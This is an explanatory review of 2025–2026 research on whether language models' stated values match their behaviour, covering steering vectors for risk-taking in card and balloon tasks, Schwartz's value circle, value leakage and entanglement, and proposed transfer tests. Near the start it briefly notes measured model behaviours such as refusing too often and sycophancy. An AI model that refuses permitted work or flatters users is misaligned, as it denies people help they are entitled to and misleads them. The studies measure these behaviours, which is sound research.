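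*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests whether the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour arises because questionnaires designed for humans ask about the wrong traits. Its 300 items instead cover things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested detail. The gap remained, and self-reports matched behaviour only on verbosity, which is a matter of manner. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated values with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios and finds that reasoning doesn't close the gap either.

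More specific questions help, within limits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions for a particular task, such as how carefully they would play a card game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour on tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in people. Broad personality traits barely predicted behaviour.

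When the questionnaire and the choices were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a positive overall correlation between them. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models' reports about sycophancy stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was not in the same conversation. The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so a test of a value component should keep the two in separate conversations.

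### Steering reports and choices with the same vector

All of these studies compare answers to different prompts, which may put the model in different internal states. Kocielnik and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of risk-taking by adding the same vector to the hidden states both when the model answered a questionnaire and when it performed a task. If one standard guides the model's questionnaire answers and its behavior in the task, the vector should change both.

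They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families.

| Family | Source of the direction | Methods | Risk-seeking side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Instructions to take or avoid risk in a named task | 2 | "Flip as many cards as possible" |
| Own choices | The model's own decisions in a task | 2 | No text, only situations in which the model would go further |
| Risk descriptions | Descriptions of a person's attitude to risk | 3 | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" |
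| Personality profiles | Broad traits, with no mention of risk | 2 | Someone outgoing, imaginative and careless |

For the own-choice family, the researchers varied the odds and rewards of a task and ranked the versions by how far the model would go in each. One method subtracts the average hidden state of the low-ranked versions from that of the high-ranked versions, and the other trains a probe to tell the two groups apart.

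In the **Columbia Card Task**, the prompt describes 32 face-down cards and states how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds a fixed number of points, while a loss card subtracts a large number and ends the round. The model chooses in advance how many cards to turn over.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model again chooses the number of pumps in advance.

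If *k* is the number of cards or pumps, the score in both tasks is

$$\log P(k > k_{\max}/2) - \log P(k \le k_{\max}/2)$$

so a higher score means that the model leans towards more than half the maximum.

One of the two questionnaires, the BFI-44, has 44 items about personality and none about risk. The researchers drew on studies of people to combine its five traits into a risk-taking profile, where openness and extraversion count towards risk-taking and the other three count against it. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do 30 risky things, such as "Betting a day's income at the horse races". The BFI-44 has 16 reverse-keyed items and DOSPERT has none, so a model that tends to give high ratings would look like a risk-taker on DOSPERT.

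The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. For each vector, the researchers measured the swing, which is the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted. The models differ greatly in how far any vector moves them. On the card task, the swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral. The researchers therefore divided each swing by the standard deviation of the swings that random directions produced in the same model on the same measure. For example, if random swings have a standard deviation of 0.05, a swing of 0.5 is an effect of 10 control standard deviations (SDs).

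An effect counted only if it exceeded 3.5 control SDs in the intended direction. Measuring effects in control SDs made the models more comparable on three of the four measures but not on DOSPERT, so averages across models are least reliable for DOSPERT.

### Descriptions moved reports, and choices moved choices

The researchers counted results by cell, meaning one vector on one measure in one model. Where a family refers to a task, the behaviour column shows the family's effect on that task.

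| Family | Behaviour: cells with an effect | Behaviour: median effect | Self-report: cells with an effect | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk descriptions and personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 SDs | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 SDs |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 SDs | Few | 1.8 SDs |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 SDs | 24 of 32 | 6.9 SDs (BFI), 33.4 SDs (DOSPERT) |

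None of the description vectors reliably made the model turn over more cards or pump a balloon further. In most cases, though, a researcher who tested them only on questionnaires would have reported a successful risk-taking vector.

Similar wording does not fully explain the effect on self-report. The personality descriptions overlap heavily with some BFI items, but the risk descriptions share fewer words with DOSPERT. The researchers also computed a direction for endorsing DOSPERT items, and its cosine similarity with one of the risk-description vectors was at most 0.036. So that vector is not simply a direction for agreeing with the items, and it may represent something general about how a risk-taker would describe themselves.

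To check whether the description vectors were simply too weak to affect behaviour, the researchers increased their strength to eight times the main setting. The average effect on behaviour stayed between 0 and 1.3 control SDs. Some cells shifted at high strength, but not consistently towards risk, and Qwen became more cautious on the card task.

The researchers also gave the models the same trait descriptions as system prompts. These prompts had much larger effects than steering at the main strength, but behaviour still moved less than a fifth as far as self-report, measured in log-odds. Weak steering therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, though the result shows that trait descriptions can have some effect on behaviour.

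The families also differ in where the researchers read the hidden states. They computed most description vectors from neutral text, and the task vectors at the point where the model gives its decision. This difference is probably not the main explanation, because the methods ranked in a broadly similar order with prompts, which involve no such reading point (a correlation of 0.62). Computing the description vectors at the decision point too would test this more directly.

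### Why task instructions seemed to work

Task-instruction vectors were the only family that changed both self-reports and behaviour, as a vector for a real risk preference should. But following the instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" means choosing a large number as well as taking risks. When the researchers projected the twelve shortcut directions out of these vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained (95% interval 18 to 47%). The cleaned vectors kept about two thirds of their effect on self-report, but their average effect on behaviour did not exceed the threshold at any strength.

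Most of the loss came from directions for quantity. One of these contrasts an instruction to "always turn over many cards" with one to turn over few, and neither instruction mentions risk, gain or loss. By itself, this direction shifted choices in the card task about one and a half times as far as the vector from the explicit risk instruction.

Low retention is ambiguous here, as it was for tone, because taking more risk means giving a larger number in both tasks. A researcher could separate risk from quantity by asking how many cards the model would leave face down. A preference for risk should lower this number, while a push towards large numbers should raise it.

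The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same projection, so a direction can change these choices without relying mainly on the listed shortcuts.

### When a direction controls only one task

The own-choice vectors had by far the largest effects on behaviour, but hardly any effect outside the task they came from. A vector from the model's balloon decisions moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. Across all the own-choice vectors, the effect on the other task was 7% of the effect on the original one (95% interval 3 to 13%). By the tests in the earlier sections alone, these vectors look like the best candidates for a risk preference, because their effects are large and they involve no descriptions that could influence the result.

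The simplest interpretation is that such a direction encodes a policy for one task, such as how many cards to turn over, because a standard for risk should also apply to pumping balloons. The failure to transfer also makes a general preference for large numbers unlikely, since that would have affected the number of pumps as well.

The way the researchers built these vectors suggests that the direction may instead represent how favourable the situation looks. The versions of the task differ in their odds and stakes, and a player with a fixed attitude to risk would still turn over more cards when fewer of them are loss cards. Steering with the direction could therefore make a bad bet seem like a good one, much as the "blissful" vector made fraud sound heartwarming. To check this, a researcher could ask the steered model how likely the next card is to be a loss card. If steering lowers the model's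 estimate, it has changed how the model judges the odds, and not necessarily how willing the model is to accept them.

The model could still have a general attitude to risk even if a direction transfers poorly between tasks. Earlier layers could represent that attitude and later layers could convert it into a number of cards, and a direction taken from the decision point might capture mostly the conversion. Averaging the directions from several tasks would preserve what they share and dilute what is specific to each. If the average worked on a new task, that would be evidence of a general attitude that the single-task directions had obscured.

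The standard could also be narrower than its name suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which behavioural measures of risk-taking correlated only weakly with one another and with self-report. It would be unreasonable to expect a model's "risk preference" to be more unified than a person's. A component that affects choices about every kind of gamble but not about physical danger might still encode a value, as long as it is labelled "gambling" rather than "risk preference".

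Reports and choices also depended on largely separate directions. Each vector kept 92 to 102% of its effect after the researchers subtracted whatever it shared with the vectors that move the other output. But removing the twelve shortcut directions from the hidden states eliminated steering of self-reports, while removing twelve random directions left it almost intact. Different vectors may therefore still rely on the same later process to produce a rating, although removing the shortcut directions also changed the answers of unsteered models.

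Interventions can move a model's self-reports and behaviour in opposite directions, so a model that describes itself as cautious may still take large risks. Self-reports may match behaviour more closely after training. Kocielnik and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on risky choices can lead it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

The study covers only risk, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each task is a single decision. An agent that can see the results of its first few gambles might behave differently. The balloon scores are also less reliable than the card scores. The models rarely answered with a bare number, so the balloon scores compare possible answers that together had only about 4% of the probability. Reports and choices might match better for benevolence than for risk, but a researcher would have to measure choices to show this.

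### Designing a transfer test

To test a benevolence vector, a researcher could build it from everyday choices, like choosing between the hospital and the restaurant, and fix its layer and strength before using it on an unrelated task. Suppose the model schedules jobs on a shared computer. If it runs another team's job first, that team saves *x* hours and the model's own job finishes *y* hours later. The prompt contains only job numbers and times, and doesn't mention neighbours or use words such as "help" or "kind". The researcher can check for remaining overlap between the everyday choices and the scheduling prompts using word counts and a text encoder.

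The trade-off is real only if the unsteered model responds to the cost. If it lets the other team go first just as often when *y* is 10 as when it is 1, giving way costs it nothing by its own standards. The researcher should therefore vary both numbers and fit the log-odds of giving way:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{give way})}{P(\text{go first})} = a + w\,x - u\,y$$

Here *w* is the weight on the other team's gain, *u* is the weight on the model's own loss, and *a* is any fixed preference for giving way. A benevolence vector should increase *w*, while a vector that only favours the polite-looking option would increase *a*. The table shows how the log-odds would change if steering raised *a* by 1 or *w* by 0.25.

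| Hours the other team saves | *a* rises by 1 | *w* rises by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | +2 |

A test in which the other team always saved four hours could not distinguish these vectors. The cases with no benefit are especially useful, because concern for others can't explain why a model gives way when nobody gains. Steering could also lower *u*, so that delays to the model's own job affected its choices less. The model would then give way more often than without steering, whether or not anyone benefits, and the log-odds of giving way would increase more for longer delays.

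The layout and answer format should not favour either result. Each option should appear equally often as A and as B. If the model answers with a number, half the prompts could ask how many hours to give the other team and half how many to keep, so that a preference for large numbers cancels out.

A null result is informative only if steering can change the model's choices in the new task. The researcher can check this by building another vector from the model's own scheduling decisions, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for each of their tasks. If that vector changes the model's choices and the benevolence vector doesn't, the benevolence vector has failed to transfer. Reporting the benevolence vector's effect as a share of the scheduling vector's effect, with random directions tested in both tasks, would show how much of the control carries over.

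## Checking whether related and opposed values move as they should

Researchers can also test a benevolence vector by checking its effect on other values. On Schwartz's circle of values, benevolence lies next to universalism and opposite power. If the vector encodes benevolence, steering with it should also make a model give more weight to the welfare of strangers and less to controlling people. There is no obvious reason to expect either effect from a vector that encodes a policy for one task.

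### Turning the circle into predictions

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turn the theory into numbers. They use a finer version of it with 20 values, which splits benevolence into caring and dependability, for example. They space the values evenly around the circle, 18° apart. If two values are *k* steps apart by the shorter route, their predicted similarity is

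$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

Benevolence: caring is 16th in the order and achievement is 5th. They are 11 steps apart one way round and 9 the other, so the angle is 9 × 18° = 162° and the predicted similarity is −0.95. The same calculation gives these predictions for other partners of benevolence: caring:

| Partner | Steps | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: concern | 1 | 18° | 0.95 |
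| Self-direction: thought | 5 | 90° | 0 |
| Power: dominance | 10 | 180° | −1 |

The researchers then compute a steering vector for each of the 20 values, subtract the average vector from each, and take the cosine similarity of every pair. They use rank correlation to compare the 190 similarities with the predictions. The correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

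Subtracting the average removes whatever the vectors share, such as a general difference between value-laden and neutral text. After that, a negative similarity between two values means they are less alike than the average pair, but their original vectors may still point in much the same direction.

### Vectors from activations and vectors from training

The dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value, and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all come from arguments that people had labelled with the values they appeal to. The main experiments use 200 examples per value.

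Four of the seven steering methods derive a vector from the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the difference between the mean activations. SAS computes the difference in sparse autoencoder features, SphericalSteer rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it, and ODESteer moves the hidden state along a curved path.

The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, start from the desired output and look for a vector that produces it. OPT, for instance, adjusts a vector until adding it makes the value-expressing answer more likely and the neutral one less likely. Many vectors may have this effect, including some that the model does not normally use to represent the value.

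The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The accuracy gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the steered base model picks the answer that expresses the target value.

| Method | Source of the vector | Correlation with the circle, base model | Correlation, instruction-tuned model | Accuracy gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
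| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Training on outputs | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Training on outputs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Training on outputs | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| Unsteered hidden states | No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

None of the correlations for the trained vectors is statistically significant, though most of these vectors steer towards the target value about as well as the others. Measuring only the target value would not have distinguished the two groups. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the trained vectors may rely on shortcuts.

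Noise could also produce the low correlation. If training on the same value twice gave two quite different vectors, their similarities to other values would be mostly random. Training each vector several times would show how much of the low correlation comes from noise. The similar accuracy is also specific to Qwen. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 18 to 20 points for SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer, but only 6 to 8 for ODESteer and the trained vectors.

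The paper reports a probability below 10⁻¹³ that chance would produce the correlation of 0.51. That probability was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but they come from only 20 vectors, and changing one vector changes 19 similarities. A better test would shuffle the names of the values around the circle many times and recompute the correlation each time. The correlation of 0.51 would probably pass this test, but some of the smaller correlations might not. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to detect values in text, includes such a shuffled circle as a control.

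The correlation rises with model size. For CAA, it is 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter version. It falls after instruction tuning for every method. The circle may therefore reflect how people write about values rather than the assistant's own standards, because it is clearest in base models, which have no settled assistant persona and predict text by writers of all kinds.

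### Do the effects of steering follow the circle?

Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19, because the similarity of two vectors does not show what steering with them does. This gave a matrix of 380 effects, with a row for each vector used and a column for each value measured. They subtracted each row's average because some vectors raise almost every value, and each column's average because some values are easier to raise than others, whichever vector is used. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, for example, found the self-enhancement values hardest to steer.

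In the corrected matrix, the vectors computed from activations had more positive effects on nearby values than on distant ones. The trained vectors showed little of this pattern in Qwen and the opposite pattern in Llama.

The correction makes the matrix easy to misread. Suppose steering towards benevolence raises accuracy on universalism by 9 points and on power by 3, the average effect of this steering is 6 points, and the two values are equally easy to raise. The corrected effects are +3 and −3, so power seems to fall even though the model chose power-expressing answers more often. A study must also report the uncorrected effects to establish that steering lowers opposed values.

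Across the seven methods and two models, a method's correlation with the circle predicted how well its effects followed the circle (0.84). Its accuracy gain on the target value predicted this almost as well (0.78), and the difference means little with only 14 data points. The gap between the two predictors was wider (0.18) on a second measure, based on Schwartz's groups of values.

### The circle could come from meaning alone

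Descriptions of caring for friends and of justice for all are similar in meaning, and neither is similar to a description of dominating people. A model could therefore represent these descriptions in a circle based on their meaning alone, without preferring any of them.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence for this possibility in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. They used text encoders to turn the 57 items of a Schwartz questionnaire into vectors and, as in *Steering Geometry*, subtracted the average vector. Across the 171 pairs of the 19 values, the similarities from the best encoder had a correlation of 0.74 with those from human answers in 49 countries. Nobody asked a model to answer the questionnaire or make a choice. The encoders may have seen the questionnaire and the theory in their training data, but that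 would also be knowledge about values rather than a preference.

The figures of 0.74 and 0.51 are not directly comparable, because Pellert and colleagues used different texts and compared their results with human data instead of an idealised circle. But their result means that finding a circle is weak evidence that a model has values. *Steering Geometry* does not compare its results with those from a text encoder or from the names of the values. Its closest baseline, the model's unsteered hidden states, may be weak because it barely separates related values from opposed ones (a difference in average similarity of 0.0009, compared with 0.39 for CAA). This would be expected if features shared by all the texts still dominated the hidden states.

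The paper does test several other explanations:

- *Wording.* A language model paraphrased every question and answer. The correlation for CAA stayed at 0.46, and that for SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.44. Particular words and phrases therefore do not explain the circle, and neither does the fact that people wrote most of the value-expressing answers while a model wrote the neutral ones. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so this check cannot answer the semantic objection.
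- *The choice of examples.* New examples gave similar results.
- *Overlapping labels.* The 25,517 examples from labelled arguments come from 9,324 arguments, so an argument appears under nearly three values on average. If people often give the same argument two neighbouring labels, the vectors for those values will be similar for that reason alone. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. About half of these examples still had several labels, so the check leaves some of the overlap in place.

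The researchers repeated the comparison with moral foundations, which the theory divides into two families. Vectors computed from activations were again more similar within a family than between families. But foundations in the same family may also be closer in meaning, so the semantic objection still applies.

Han and colleagues ran a circle test on the axes that their prompted and unprompted value vectors share. These axes matched Schwartz's circle better than random baselines did, while the axes for the difference between prompted and unprompted vectors did not form a circle. This suggests that the difference has more to do with instructions than with particular values. But beating random baselines only rules out chance, so the shared axes could still encode the meaning of value-laden text.

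A text baseline could separate these explanations. A researcher would run the same answers through a text encoder, subtract neutral from value-expressing ones, and calculate the similarities between values. Let *E* be the similarities of the steering vectors, *T* the predictions of the theory and *S* the similarities from the encoder. The partial correlation measures how well the theory predicts the steering vectors beyond what the encoder already explains:

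$$r_{ET\cdot S} = \frac{r_{ET} - r_{ES}\,r_{TS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ES}^2)(1 - r_{TS}^2)}}$$

Suppose the steering vectors correlate at 0.5 with Schwartz's theory and 0.6 with the encoder, and the encoder correlates at 0.7 with the theory. The partial correlation between the vectors and the theory, controlling for the encoder, is then only 0.14, so most of the apparent agreement with Schwartz would come from similarity in meaning. The most informative pairs of values are those whose distance differs between the human and encoder maps. In Pellert and colleagues' results, for instance, stimulation is closer to hedonism in the encoder's map than in the human one.

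### A model's values may form a different pattern

A model that fails the circle test may still have values. Schwartz's circle summarises how values vary among people. For example, people who care more than others about benevolence tend to care less about power. A model could have one standard for helping others and another for gaining control without the two being opposed.

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn from the model itself which values influence which others. They gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a questionnaire on 17 values under 101 role settings, each combined with 25 ways of steering with a sparse autoencoder feature. An algorithm then inferred a graph of these influences from the answers. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory, and they tested both graphs on new roles and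 questions.

| Model and intervention | Predicted changes that occurred: learned graph | Predicted changes that occurred: GPT-4o's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompt | 69% | 51% |
| Gemma, feature steering | 57% | 43% |
| Llama, role prompt | 57% | 45% |
| Llama, feature steering | 74% | 49% |

The learned graph predicts better, but values it did not predict would change also changed 46 to 56% of the time. The test counts change in either direction, so it does not check whether opposed values move in opposite directions. GPT-4o's graph is also a poor stand-in for the human pattern, because Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible or in conflict, not which values causally affect others.

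Learning the pattern first is still a good idea. A researcher could measure how the unsteered model trades benevolence against other values in one set of choices, use those measurements to predict the side effects of steering with a benevolence vector, and test the predictions on a different set.

### Measuring value leakage

Engineers who want to adjust one value usually treat effects on other values as a fault. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, call an unintended increase in another value "value leakage". Let $C_j(i)$ be the percentage of answers that express value *j* when the researchers steer towards value *i*, and $C_j(0)$ the percentage without steering. The leakage from *i* to *j* is

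$$L_{i \to j} = \frac{\max\left(C_j(i) - C_j(0),\; 0\right)}{C_j(j) - C_j(0)}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that steering towards *i* raises *j* half as much as steering towards *j* itself does. In Llama-3-8B, the ratio averaged 0.673 over all pairs of ten values for the value vectors of Jin and colleagues, and 0.402 for the new method, which edits neurons.

The new method, NeVA, first trains a probe for each value. In each layer, it selects the roughly 3% of neurons whose output vectors are most closely aligned with the probe's direction or its opposite. If *m* is a neuron's activation and *s* the cosine between its output vector and the probe's direction, the edited activation is

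$$m' = m\left(1 + \beta\,\text{sign}(m)\,\text{sign}(s)\right)$$

With β = 0.9, a supporting neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3.8, and an opposing neuron's falls from 2 to 0.2. Every edit therefore pushes the hidden state along the probe's direction, so the method inherits any shortcut the probe has learned. Editing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

NeVA's lower ratio could come from stronger steering rather than less leakage, because a larger gain on the target increases the denominator. Steering towards achievement raised the share of answers expressing it from 6% to 28% with the older vectors and to 52% with NeVA, gains of 22 and 46 points. If steering towards power raised achievement by 15 points under both methods, the leakage would be the same, but the ratio would be 15/22 = 0.68 for the older vectors and 15/46 = 0.33 for NeVA. Comparing the methods at strengths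 that raise the target equally would remove this problem.

The measure also ignores decreases, so it cannot show whether opposed values fall. It counts a rise in universalism under benevolence steering as leakage, even though Schwartz's theory predicts that rise. Yang and colleagues partly address this by checking where the leakage goes. With NeVA, most of it stays within the steered value's own group, one of four in Schwartz's theory, while with the older vectors it spreads more widely. Yang and colleagues regard some leakage between neighbouring values as unavoidable. A complete absence of leakage would even be evidence against a vector encoding a human-like value.

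### Building response pairs that isolate one value

Sometimes the vectors for different values overlap because of how researchers chose the texts. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, studied 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in scenarios that usually involve several of them. They first contrasted responses that follow all of a scenario's values with responses that violate them all. Because different values shared many of the same pairs, their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94 and mostly represented compliance in general.

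Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) changes one value at a time:

1. Choose a scenario with several values, and pick one as the target.
2. Generate one response with a prompt that lists all the values and another with a prompt that omits the target.
3. Keep the pair only if a judge model finds that the first response complies with the target value and the second does not.
4. Check that both responses also comply with at least half of the other values.
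5. Average the differences in hidden states over the remaining pairs.

| Model | Pairs kept, of about 2,965 | Average absolute cosine, all values contrasted | Average absolute cosine, VIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 384 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 803 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 753 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

Part of this drop could be noise. In Qwen, each value's vector comes from only about 18 of the 384 pairs, and random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions make vectors look unrelated. To check this, a researcher could compute each vector twice from separate halves of its pairs. If the two innovation vectors are hardly more similar to each other than the innovation vector is to the confidentiality vector, the low overlap is not evidence about the values. The isolation is also imperfect because a response can fail to comply simply by not addressing the target value, so the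 vector may partly encode whether the response mentions the subject.

To test whether the vectors control values separately, Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in the target value by the average absolute change in the others. The ratio was −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Steering towards a value reduced compliance with it in Qwen and Mistral, and the target value did not change more than the others in any model. So a low cosine between two vectors does not guarantee that a researcher can adjust one value without affecting the other. When the researchers combined the vectors and listed the relevant values in the prompt, all three models followed every value in a larger share of scenarios than with the prompt alone, but the gain was statistically clear only in Phi.

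### Telling expected spillover from entanglement

Some side effects should follow from a value, while others show that the model has confused two things. The clearest way to tell them apart is to measure something that should not depend on the value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, did this with moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad actions and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, the action stayed the same but a background object, such as a watch, became more expensive.

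People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water. Its price ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with how moral the action was and at most 0.30 with the real price. But neither grammar nor price affected its moral ratings. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40 when the researchers matched how predictable the sentences were, so rare wording does not explain the result.

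The researchers then reversed the part of the hidden states along a moral direction. At the best layer, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change. The moral direction had therefore been interfering with the model's ratings of price and grammar, which are not moral properties.

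A researcher can combine this design with the circle. The table shows what to look for when steering towards benevolence.

| What the researcher measures | Expected spillover | Sign of entanglement or a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that help strangers, in neutral language | A moderate rise | A rise only when the options contain caring words |
| Choices that give the model control over people | A fall | A rise, as with a vector for general approval |
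| Choices between following one's own ideas and accepting received ones | Little change, since the values are about 90° apart | A large change in either direction |
| Ratings of grammar and estimates of price | No change | Any change beyond that from random directions |

The first three rows assume that the model's values are arranged like people's, so a surprising result there could also mean that they are arranged differently. The last row doesn't depend on this assumption. If a benevolence vector raises the model's estimate of a watch's price, the researcher can subtract the direction responsible and steer again. The price estimates should return to normal, and the model should still choose the drive to hospital.
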